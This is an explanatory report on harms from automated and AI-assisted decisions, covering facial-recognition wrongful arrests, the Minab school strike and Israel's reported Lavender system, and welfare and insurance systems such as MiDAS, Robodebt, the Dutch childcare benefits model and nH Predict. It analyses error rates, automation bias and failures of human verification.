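Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, became a suspect in a series of bank frauds in Fargo, North Dakota. *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*, from FOX 9, describes charges involving a fake US Army identity card and thousands of dollars withdrawn in April and May 2025. Fargo police did not have their own face-recognition software. Ratanpal (2026) reported for MPR News that police in West Fargo, a separate city with a similar case, had run the suspects' fake IDs through their software, and that this search led to Lipps.

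West Fargo's police charged no one and later said, in a statement carried by KEYT, that they did not have enough evidence. Fargo's police had the same search result but treated it as grounds for an arrest, and a judge signed a warrant on 1 July 2025. The comparison isn't perfect, because Fargo's police may have had other evidence that has not been made public.

Unlike Dillon's, this search started from the photo on a fake identity card, which could have shown anyone. Even a correct match would only have identified the person in the photo, and police would still have needed to show that she was the woman at the bank counter. Surveillance video could have helped. Lipps alleges in her lawsuit, as A&E summarises it, that the woman on the video had a different build, features and tattoos. Bank records also placed Lipps in Tennessee, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee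 Grandma* (2026). Police could have checked both the video and the records before anyone asked for a warrant.

News reports put her time in jail at between "more than five months" and six months. Fargo police and her lawyers agree that officers in Tennessee arrested her on 14 July, and the case ended on 24 December, 163 days later. She spent more than three months of that time in Tennessee before her transfer to North Dakota. It is less clear how much of her time in jail was due to the face search. FOX 9 reports that, according to police, the arrest in Tennessee was for a probation violation, and nobody has fully explained why she stayed there so long.

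Fargo's police first defended their safeguards, but on 24 March 2026 their chief admitted mistakes. The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), a policy dated the next day, requires officers to record in the case report any request to an outside centre for a search. Lipps has since sued the city and a detective for $10 million (Coen, *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*, 2026). The city has asked a federal judge to dismiss the case (Electric 94.9, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit*, 2026).

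Police in Maryland obtained warrants for the arrest of Kimberlee Williams, who lives in Oklahoma, after a face search. INCLO, an international network of civil liberties groups, writes that nobody checked whether she could have been at the scene. Before asking a judge for a warrant, the police could have looked for any sign that she had travelled to Maryland. Guards at a military base found the warrants in 2021, when she drove up to a checkpoint with her daughter to deliver food. She spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges, and was then released in Maryland in December with no phone and no money. This account comes from her supporters.

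In September 2023, the face-recognition system at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, flagged Jason Killinger as a "100% match" for a man the casino had banned. Killinger showed the responding police officer a driving licence and other documents in his own name. According to his lawsuit, the officer decided that the documents must be false or that Killinger had two identities, arrested him and took him to jail, where his fingerprints proved who he was.

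In Dillon's case, police failed to look for evidence that was easy to get, whereas the Reno officer had such evidence in hand and explained it away, which is automation bias in the strict sense. More documents would probably not have helped, but a fingerprint check before the trip to jail would have, because it would have tested both Killinger's papers and the software's match against independent evidence.

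In England, Thames Valley Police used a search of custody photos to identify a suspect in a burglary in Milton Keynes. The *Guardian* reported in February 2026 that officers then arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at his home in Southampton, about 100 miles away, and held him for nearly ten hours. Choudhury said that the man in the footage looked much younger than he did. The force replied that the investigating officers had based the arrest on their own visual assessment after the search. That may well be true, but they were judging the same resemblance that the software had found. They could have caught the error by asking him, before the arrest, where he had been on the day of the burglary.

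### How many departments and how many arrests

These cases came to light because someone complained. For a more systematic investigation, *Arrested by AI* (2025), *Washington Post* reporters MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer identified 75 US police departments that used face recognition. Forty of them provided records of cases in which it had led to arrests. The records from 17 lacked enough detail to tell whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the remaining 23 departments, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime.

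That is 65% of the departments whose practice the reporters could judge. The share among all 75 could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the other 52 had ever made such an arrest, to 89%, if all of them had. Departments that keep good records and release them may be more careful than the rest.

The figure counts departments rather than arrests, so a department could make hundreds of sound arrests and still be among the 15 because of one made without independent evidence. Such an arrest isn't necessarily a mistake, because the software is sometimes right. The review does show that police outside Jacksonville Beach and Fargo also failed to corroborate matches, even though most of the 15 departments had policies against this.

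One of several counts of plainly wrongful arrests comes from Dillon's lawyers, who put the number of publicly known US cases at 15 in the summer of 2026. They say that in more than half of these cases, a witness had picked the innocent person out of a line-up. Their complaint names 14 wrongly arrested people, including Dillon but not counting Lynch, whom a Florida court convicted. The fifteenth is probably Killinger, who was arrested in Nevada, since the ACLU of Maryland lists Nevada among the states with a known case and the complaint names nobody from there.

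The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives a different total, nine or more as of March 2026. News4JAX (2026), a Jacksonville television station, attributed a figure of more than two dozen since 2019 to Dillon's lawyers, two days after the lawyers had filed a complaint that gave 15. The complaint's figure is easier to trust because nearly all of the people it counts are named and many have court cases.

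The count in Dillon's complaint is already out of date. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) covers the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested for cheque fraud in 2024 and who is now suing the detective. The complaint does not include him, so the total by November 2026 was at least 16.

More cases from past years will probably emerge. Dillon's complaint gives the dates of arrest and of first publicity for 13 other people. The median gap between the two dates is eight months, but Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St. Louis took more than three years to become public, and Kimberlee Williams's took nearly five. Both arrests happened in 2021, and neither was public by the end of 2024.

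Sixteen arrests in at least ten states show that the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit was not an isolated mistake. ACLU of Georgia recalls that defenders of the technology described it in 2021 as unfortunate but isolated. The cases have much in common, including searches that crossed state lines and line-ups that followed the search. Most of the people on the ACLU's list are Black, according to INCLO. Higher false-match rates for some groups could account for part of that, but so could differences in whom police search for and whose photos are in the databases. Sixteen cases are too few to separate these causes.

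### The case for searches as leads

Police who defend face recognition generally describe it as a way to find leads, as the Pinellas statement does. The argument has force. When the Jacksonville Beach investigator sent out his bulletin, he had an image of a face but no name, and his searches of local booking photos had found nobody. A list of possible names from a much larger database could have given him somewhere to start.

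A lead can be worth following even if it is probably wrong. In the earlier calculation, a candidate from a search of 38.5 million images had a 1.6% chance of being the culprit. If missing the culprit counts as a loss of 1, looking into such a candidate is worthwhile as long as the effort and harm involved count as less than 0.016. A raid on someone's house would exceed that limit, but checking a home address or looking up a car might not. Police can then put more effort into the few candidates who remain after these quick checks. This way, even a search that mostly returns innocent people could help, provided that officers are prepared to drop a lead when a check goes against it. They also have to be careful about who else acts on the lead. West Fargo's police charged no one, but their false lead to Angela Lipps still contributed to her months in jail, because Fargo's police then obtained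 a warrant.

The strongest examples come from cases where the photo was good and police could verify the answer. In June 2018, police in Anne Arundel County, Maryland, used a face search to identify a man in custody who had just killed five people at the *Capital Gazette* newspaper and would not give his name. Because they already had the right man, an error would have given them the wrong name for him but would not have led them to jail the wrong person.

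Figures on the benefits of face searches are much harder to find than anecdotes. The New York Police Department has reported that its detectives made 9,850 requests for face searches in 2019 and got 2,510 possible matches, 68 of them in murder cases. The tool therefore gave detectives a lead in about a quarter of requests, but the figures do not show how many of the matches were the right person, or how many of the crimes police would have solved anyway.

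Police are right that better-trained officers would have avoided most of the arrests described here. But the same people will go on using the system, so it can't be judged only by how it works when users follow all the instructions. In Dillon's case, according to his lawyers, the results were already defined as mere leads in the written policy. The investigator, the prosecutors and the judge all accepted one as more than a lead.

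### What case records leave out

The 16 arrests are hard to turn into an error rate, partly because there is no national figure for the number of arrests that followed a search. That total is needed to estimate the risk that a search result will put the wrong person in jail. Dillon's lawyers stated in their June complaint that FACES alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, or about 100,000 a year, although they left the figure out of the amended version. Sixteen known errors in seven years look negligible next to totals like that, but most searches do not end in an arrest.

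The case records also don't show how many of those arrests were right, because they are equally consistent with very low and high error rates. If police had made 100,000 arrests after face searches and all the mistakes had become public, the 16 known mistakes would mean an error rate of 0.016%, and face recognition would look more reliable than most evidence police use. If police had made only 1,000 arrests and just one mistake in ten had become public, the error rate would be 16%.

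The last gap is errors that nobody has found. Many of the people in the known cases had unusually strong proof of innocence. Dillon lived 300 miles from the crime, Richardson was at work 400 miles away, and Lipps and Kimberlee Williams were in other states. Randal Reid, whom police in Georgia arrested on a Louisiana warrant in 2022, had never been to Louisiana. Some of these distances are to be expected, since large databases contain far more lookalikes from elsewhere than from the neighbourhood, but distance also makes a mistake much easier to prove.

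Someone who lives close to the scene has no such advantage, and may not learn that a face search contributed to the arrest. Lynch did learn of the search, but could not get the records he wanted for challenging it before his trial. If a wrongly identified man lives two streets away, was home alone that night and pleads guilty to avoid a longer sentence, the police will record his arrest as a success.

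## Case records of military strikes

Outsiders can seldom get records of mistaken military strikes like the police notes and warrant application quoted in Robert Dillon's lawsuit. The victims may be dead and the files are secret, so the public has to rely on satellite photos, survivors and anonymous officials who talk to reporters. This limits what anyone can conclude about the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 and Israel's reported use of a system called Lavender in Gaza.

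### From a database entry to a strike

The US military usually chooses fixed targets, such as bases and depots, well before it attacks them. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Each target has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), which carries *Washington Post* reporting.

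Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes six phases of military targeting. The commander states the objectives. Analysts develop and rank targets, and planners work out which weapons would suit each one. The commander then decides what to hit and assigns forces, crews plan and carry out the attack, and analysts assess the damage.

Most of the checking happens in the second phase. After someone nominates a site, military doctrine requires the targeting staff to confirm from all available intelligence that it is still a lawful target. Military lawyers review the nomination, and other staff estimate how many civilians the attack might harm. A commander, usually a three-star officer, approves the nomination. Reviewers check the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the attack, according to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026).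 Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional procedure that tests the intelligence behind a target, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a *Los Angeles Times* investigation.

Several people review a target, but they may all be reading the same database entry. If that entry wrongly lists a school as a "naval facility", a lawyer who reads it has no reason to object, and staff who rely on it to estimate civilian harm won't count the children inside. Checking the entry requires independent evidence about the site, such as a recent satellite photo or a web search.

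Palantir's Maven Smart System is used at several of these points. It combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, and staff can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging. It can also suggest targets, rank them and recommend weapons. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, scans and summarises documents for it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites US officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs the war, said that people would always make the final decisions, but that AI could reduce hours or even days of work to seconds.

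Maven recognised objects with about 60% accuracy overall, compared with 84% for human analysts, and with below 30% accuracy in conditions such as bad weather. Air Force Times takes these figures from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. They are old and have little bearing on Minab, where the building was in plain view and had been in US records for years.

### The strike on the school in Minab

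The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on the morning of 28 February 2026. Within a few hours, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Teachers had been phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. A surviving teacher remembers a second missile less than a minute after the first, according to Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian casualties. Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target between missiles, which would hardly have been possible in under a minute.

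Most counts of the dead lie between 156 and 175. The Minab county prosecutor gave the lowest, 156, in April, when he revised an earlier official total of 168. His figure includes a six-month-old fetus. Airwars gives a range of 157 to 168, including at least 123 children. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Iranian authorities told the *New York Times* at least 175 people had died. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites an Iranian state media count of 182, made up of 168 children and 14 teachers. The count of children is probably an error, since other reports give 168 as the total for all victims. The United States has not acknowledged any deaths.

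The school building had once belonged to the base. Satellite images show that a fence separated the two by 2016, and that the school later had its own entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. A Reuters investigation published in The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found that the school also had a website with photos of its pupils.

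CENTCOM officers set the coordinates using DIA data that still labelled the building a military target, according to The New York Times (2026), whose unnamed sources knew the findings of a preliminary military inquiry. *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) also quotes sources who blamed old data. One of the *Post*'s sources said the list described the building as a factory. The accounts differ about the label, but in each the school was a target because it was wrongly described.

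At least one analyst had noticed the change and in 2019 recorded it in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder. Staff reviewed the building several times and never updated its entry. A US official likewise told the Associated Press that the finding did not reach the people who developed targets, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The US government had therefore held the correct information for about seven years without copying it from one system to the other.

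The 1980s target database still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the DIA, which may help explain why nobody corrected this entry.

A separate check against the Pentagon's no-strike list, which covers protected sites such as schools and hospitals, could have caught the mistake. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's office for protecting civilians, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. He said Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to the office had stopped updates to it. Bryant is one of the few insiders in this case who have given their names.

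In July, three unnamed sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. According to The New Arab's summary, the warnings were alerts built into the platform staff use to develop targets. If the sources are right, this was the opposite of automation bias, because the software correctly flagged a doubt and people dismissed it. How careless that was depends on how many entries carried the same alert. If nearly every old entry did, the alert would not have helped staff decide which to check first.

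The official investigation has moved slowly. After a preliminary inquiry, CENTCOM opened a fuller investigation and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On 19 May, Cooper told Congress that the investigation was nearly finished. He said that the reported attack on the school "correlated" with a US strike but did not accept responsibility, and he described the school as part of an active base. By early July, much of the work was complete and CENTCOM was reviewing the findings. Around then, President Trump said that he had not read the report and did not think the United States was to blame. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July, according to Stewart and Ali (2026) in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had still not released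 them on 26 November, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

### Did AI cause the strike?

No published source shows that a model's score selected the school. Investigators considered whether AI models or other data programs were to blame, but officials told *The New York Times* that this was unlikely. A former senior defence official told the *Post* that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. In *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, the blogger dolos thinks the target came from an old database entry and an old war plan, though this is inference, not reporting.

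The US military has made the same kind of mistake without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

Maven may still have played a part in the Minab strike. The *Post* reports that it suggested targets, issued precise coordinates and ranked targets by importance during the planning, while *The New York Times* reports that CENTCOM officers created the coordinates for the school from DIA data. Both could be true if the officers did this in Maven. Just Security suggests that the software may have "laundered" the old classification by giving it a false air of analytical confidence. This could happen if ten-year-old entries look the same on the screen as those from last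 week. The alerts that CNN's sources describe make this less likely if the officers who approved the strike could see them.

O'Connor lists "an over-reliance on AI" among the reported causes, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. No model picked the school, but "over-reliance" could still be a fair description if staff trusted Maven to catch bad entries.

A more serious argument is that operators have so little time to review targets that mistakes are inevitable, as Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Three people who know the vetting process told the *Post* that, given the campaign's speed and scale, older targets may not have been checked again.

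Analysts had more time to check each target than the 86 seconds implied by a rate of a thousand targets a day. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war. If an analyst needs an hour to compare a fixed site with recent images and search for it online, checking 1,000 sites would take 1,000 hours, which 63 analysts could manage in two days of eight-hour shifts. The DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery, have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the regional commands. If each check takes ten hours, the same job needs 625 analysts, and the case for blaming speed is much stronger.

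The hour is a guess, and these analysts had other work. Staff had also added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. But speed explains less about Minab than it would about a strike three weeks into the war, because the school was a fixed building hit on the first day, and the United States and Israel had chosen that day. A commander who wanted more time to check targets could have asked for a later start or a shorter list.

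Human Rights Watch points out that the laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Feasibility depends partly on the time available. Just Security argues that relying on years-old data about a fixed site is hard to reconcile with that duty when commercial satellite images showed a school there. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

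It is also uncertain whether a slower campaign would have spared the school. Without Maven, planners might have struck fewer sites on the first day, but the Revolutionary Guard's navy was a top target, so they would probably have kept a building they believed was part of its base on the list.

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. Software could have compared old and new satellite images or found the school online. The military already had computer vision tools that could look for changes, but reviewers normally sent a target to them only after noticing something odd, which works poorly for changes nobody has noticed. Automatically searching public maps for every target would be better, because map listings do not depend on the DIA's records. Someone would still have to act on the results, and in the Minab case, if CNN's sources are right, officials had already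 ignored one automatic warning.

The evidence so far points to an outdated record that people failed to recheck, but faster targeting can multiply such failures. If one fixed target in 1,000 has a dangerously wrong entry, a force that strikes 13,000 targets in a month will make about 13 such mistakes, perhaps before it has understood the first. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which copies current practice can speed up such errors.

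### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into Israel's use of AI in the Gaza war. It relied mainly on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that a program called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. In the first weeks of the war, they said, it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The number depended on where the army set the rating threshold.

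The officers said the army approved wide use of the system after staff checked a sample of several hundred marked people and found that about 90% belonged to Hamas. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 were marked by mistake. It may not have held, because a lower threshold would normally add weaker cases. Staff also had to check the sample against their own intelligence, and if that overlapped with Lavender's data, they could have missed Lavender's errors.

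Even if the 90% figure were correct, it would fall just short of the 0.91 threshold for an arrest in the earlier example, and a wrongful death is far worse than a wrongful arrest. The harm also extended beyond the person marked. Two of Abraham's sources said the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks, and the sources said it often struck such men at home.

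One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. At that pace, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The check made some sense because Hamas's armed wing had no women, so any woman on the list had to be an error. But officers said the list also mistakenly included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. A man in any of these groups would pass the check however conscientious the officer was, so for nearly all the men on the list it was a rubber stamp.

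The Israeli military denied the central claims, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Part of this dispute may be about words, since a program that cross-references intelligence could also be used to rank people. Abraham cites a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli officer described software that had picked out "dangerous" people in 2021 by their similarity to known militants. The public lecture is evidence that the army had such a tool, but it does not show how long anyone spent checking targets in 2023. The two sides contradict each other on that point, because nobody can independently examine in 20 seconds whether a man is a militant.

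The figures of 37,000 people, a 10% error rate and 20 seconds all come from Abraham's anonymous sources. Their accounts are more credible than rumours because they are detailed and some of the sources took part in what they describe. However, the 20 seconds is one officer's description of his own work, not a measured average. The accused institution made its denial on the record but has not published the data that could test it.

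### What secrecy does to the evidence

Several news organisations reported that old data led to the strike on Minab, but much of their reporting relies on unnamed people who had learned of the same military inquiry. The reports are therefore weaker confirmation than they seem. If the inquiry was wrong, so are all the stories based on it. Readers cannot tell how far the sources overlap.

Unnamed sources, even honest ones, may also have reasons to favour one explanation. An official who worked on Maven might prefer to blame an old database, while an analyst whose warnings were ignored might prefer to blame commanders. Reporters can't question Pentagon officials under oath or demand their emails, as Dillon's lawyers can with the detective.

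Public evidence can make up for some of this. The photos of the school's painted walls do not depend on anyone's word, and weapons experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile that only the United States is known to have used in this war. Such evidence has since become harder to get. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) reports that by April, the satellite company Planet Labs was withholding all its images of the Middle East from the public at the US government's request. Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign journalists out, and families in Minab feared punishment for speaking.

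Secrecy also prevents anyone from calculating an error rate. Cooper told Congress that his staff had looked into 39 reported incidents and found that only the one in Minab matched a US strike. That would be a remarkably low number for a campaign of this size, but outsiders cannot check the other 38. They also cannot find out how many bad entries reviewers caught before a launch, which would show whether the reviews work.

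Satellite photos can prove that the building was a school, and experiments like Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's aircraft identification task can measure how far people defer to a machine, but neither can show what the reviewers saw on their screens or did before this strike. If Maven or the target database logs its users' actions, investigators could use those military records to find out who last opened the school's entry, whether an alert appeared, and whether anyone looked at a recent image before approving the strike. The Pentagon took less than a month to publish details of its mistaken strike in Kabul, which killed ten civilians in August 2021.

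## Audits and official inquiries into denied benefits and health cover

Auditors and parliamentary inquiries can examine a welfare agency's files, and sometimes a health insurer's, whereas outsiders can't see the Pentagon's files on Minab. Agencies and insurers also make the same kind of decision thousands of times, so investigators can count errors instead of reconstructing a single case. Not all the systems they have examined relied on anything like AI. Michigan's unemployment agency only compared records and applied fixed rules. The Dutch tax office and a US insurer's subsidiary did use something like AI, the first to produce a risk score and the second to forecast how many days a patient would spend in a nursing facility.

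### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Bridge Michigan describes it as designed to find fraud and to operate without human oversight. MiDAS compared what claimants had told the agency with other records, such as employers' wage reports. When the two conflicted, the software could stop payments, open a case with an overpayment and a fraud penalty, and send a questionnaire. It matched data and then applied fixed rules, without estimating how likely it was that a claimant had lied.

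Records can conflict for innocent reasons. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread a quarter's pay evenly over its 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, lost her job, and truthfully reported no earnings after that. The software would calculate that she had earned $500 a week while drawing benefits.

The questionnaire gave claimants a chance to explain. It asked whether they had deliberately given false information, offered a list of reasons to tick, and allowed ten days for a reply. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If a claimant did not reply, the software recorded fraud.

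Grant Bauserman, who later led a lawsuit against the agency, received benefits from October 2013 to March 2014. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals (2020), the agency sent him and his former employer a questionnaire about suspected unreported earnings in October 2014, about seven months after his benefits ended. Asking the employer was sensible because the company could say which weeks its payments covered, but its answer could help him only if someone read it.

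A fraud finding meant repaying the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, with interest. Someone with a supposed overpayment of $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest. The agency could collect by taking wages and tax refunds, and a lawsuit challenged the refund seizures (Michigan Public, *Lawsuit says state illegally seized tax returns from workers*, 2015). The state auditor later found that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people proper notice, which kept them from appealing in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

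MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state reviewed some of these cases and found that 93% were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) specifies that this rate applies to cases the computer had decided. The agency finished a fuller review in 2017, and press accounts of it usually give error rates of 85% for findings by the computer alone and 44% for findings involving staff. "Wrong" here means that there was no fraud, though some of these claimants may still have been overpaid by mistake.

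The comparison does not show that human review cut the error rate by about half, because the agency had not divided the cases at random. Staff could have caught many errors or none. They may have handled the cases in which someone had answered the questionnaire, which would have been easier to get right whoever decided them. "Some part" could also mean anything from an interview to a single click.

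Staff took part in thousands of findings, and 44% of those were wrong, so their involvement did not guarantee accuracy. A clerk who saw only an averaged weekly wage would have had nothing to check it against.

Even this lower error rate is too high for such a severe penalty. By the earlier formula, if 56% of findings are right, acting on them is worthwhile only if a wrongful accusation does less than 1.3 times the harm of a missed fraud. If 7% are right, a wrongful accusation must do less than about a thirteenth of that harm.

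The state auditor also found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings survived. Open Minds calls this a 92% error rate for MiDAS, although it covers only people who appealed, who would normally be expected to have stronger cases than those who did not. The state's own review, which did not depend on appeals, found almost the same rate. This suggests that people who never appealed were about as likely to be innocent, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of cases differ.

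Michigan's claimants sued in 2015. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that they could seek damages for due process violations, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that autumn.

### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake with even simpler arithmetic. Between 2015 and 2019, its government raised debts against hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The software divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight.

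Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged a person's annual income across the year's 26 fortnights. If a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, the software assigned him A$1,000 a fortnight and treated it as undeclared income in the 13 fortnights when he had truthfully reported none. He had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that averaging alone could not establish a debt, and in 2023 a royal commission condemned the scheme.

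The scheme wrongly assumed that people earn the same amount every fortnight. A reviewer who checked the division would have confirmed every debt, because the division was correct. The process used no score, so it had no threshold that anyone could have raised. The officials who could have corrected the assumption about earnings were the ones who designed the scheme.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

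The Netherlands helps parents pay for childcare. About 583,000 households received this benefit at the time of an investigation by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority. Parents got the money in advance, based on estimates of their income and childcare hours, and the tax office settled the difference later.

The tax office used a risk classification model to choose which applications to check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021), the model scored each application for the risk that it was inaccurate. The model was a self-learning algorithm, so it counts as AI, unlike MiDAS or Robodebt. Inaccuracy is much broader than fraud, because it includes honest mistakes, such as a parent wrongly estimating next year's working hours.

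The model used "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" as an input and gave higher scores to applicants who were not citizens, according to Amnesty findings reported by DutchNews (2021). The tax office also kept secret blacklists of suspected fraudsters, which mixed credible tips with unsubstantiated ones. A press article in the AI Incident Database says that being on a blacklist raised a person's score. An official who saw a high score and a blacklist entry could easily have treated them as separate grounds for suspicion, even though the entry had raised the score.

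High-scoring applications went to an official for a manual check. Amnesty found that the official knew the application was high-risk but not why. With no reason to confirm or reject, the official could only look for something wrong. Childcare claims involve contracts, invoices, timesheets and proof of payment, so the official could often find a problem.

The most damage came next, when the tax office took the law to mean that parents who could not account for all their childcare costs had no right to any of the benefit. A family that had received €9,000 and lacked receipts for €500 could have to repay all €9,000. This all-or-nothing rule determined the size of the debt, and the score had no effect on it.

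Parents could appeal, but the highest Dutch administrative court upheld the tax office's decisions for years, until it changed its position in October 2019. DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports that the head of the data protection authority called the earlier rulings unprecedented in their seriousness.

The parents had both a human reviewer and a court, and neither stopped the repayments. Automation bias may have played a part, since an official who expects to find a problem will search harder for one. But even an unbiased official could have correctly found a missing receipt and applied the rule as written. The model may even have been fairly accurate at flagging incomplete applications, since a missing receipt makes an application incomplete.

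Many parents also became suspects without the model, because the tax office investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped the benefits of the families who used them. BTW Media notes that selection was not a final decision and warns against treating the regulator's findings on nationality as applying to every file. Scrapping the model would have spared some families the check, but the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined others.

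In July 2020 the regulator called the tax office's use of dual nationality unlawful and discriminatory. According to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020), the office should have deleted its records of dual nationality in 2014 but still held them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018. That figure is more than twice the number of households receiving childcare benefit, so it can't be a count of the victims. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021).

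Tens of thousands of Dutch parents were wrongly accused of fraud. Parliament's first inquiry concluded in December 2020 that officials had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the next month. A second inquiry blamed ministers, parliament and the courts. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) summarises its 500-page report, which says that the authorities were "blind to people, blind to justice" and that the same thing could happen again. NL Times (2026) reported in May that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

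### nH Predict and nursing care in the United States

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older people. More than half of its members are now in Medicare Advantage, under which the government pays a private insurer a set amount per member, so the insurer makes more money if a patient recovers somewhere cheaper. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, puts the average cost of a stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2022 at about $14,650, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of home health visits.

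naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group since 2020, manages this kind of care for UnitedHealthcare and other insurers. Its nH Predict software compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay in a nursing facility. The output is a forecast in days. It is neither a probability that the patient no longer needs care nor a version of Medicare's own rule, which depends on whether this particular patient needs skilled care every day.

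The Senate report describes a patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019 with a forecast stay of 16.6 days. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth refused further cover on day 17. If half of similar patients stay longer than forecast, an insurer that always stopped paying when the forecast ran out would cut off half of them before they would normally leave. A single case is not enough to establish whether naviHealth did this routinely.

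In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in November 2023, a group of patients and families allege that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict model in place of doctors to refuse care. AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* quotes their complaint as saying that the company knew the model had a 90% error rate and that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. The 90% figure comes from denials that were reversed after an appeal, so it is not an error rate for all denials.

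UnitedHealth denies the central claim, most fully in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The company says its roughly 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but cannot refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, doctors who, by its account, decide without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators do use the tool to help set when they review whether a stay should continue.

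If this is accurate, the forecast still has some influence. Cover ends only after a review, and a patient with a forecast of 16 days could face that review sooner than one with a forecast of 30. This need not matter if a doctor then judges the case afresh, but that takes time, and there are about 16 coordinators for each medical director. A director would have half an hour per case if every coordinator referred one a day, and six minutes if every coordinator referred five.

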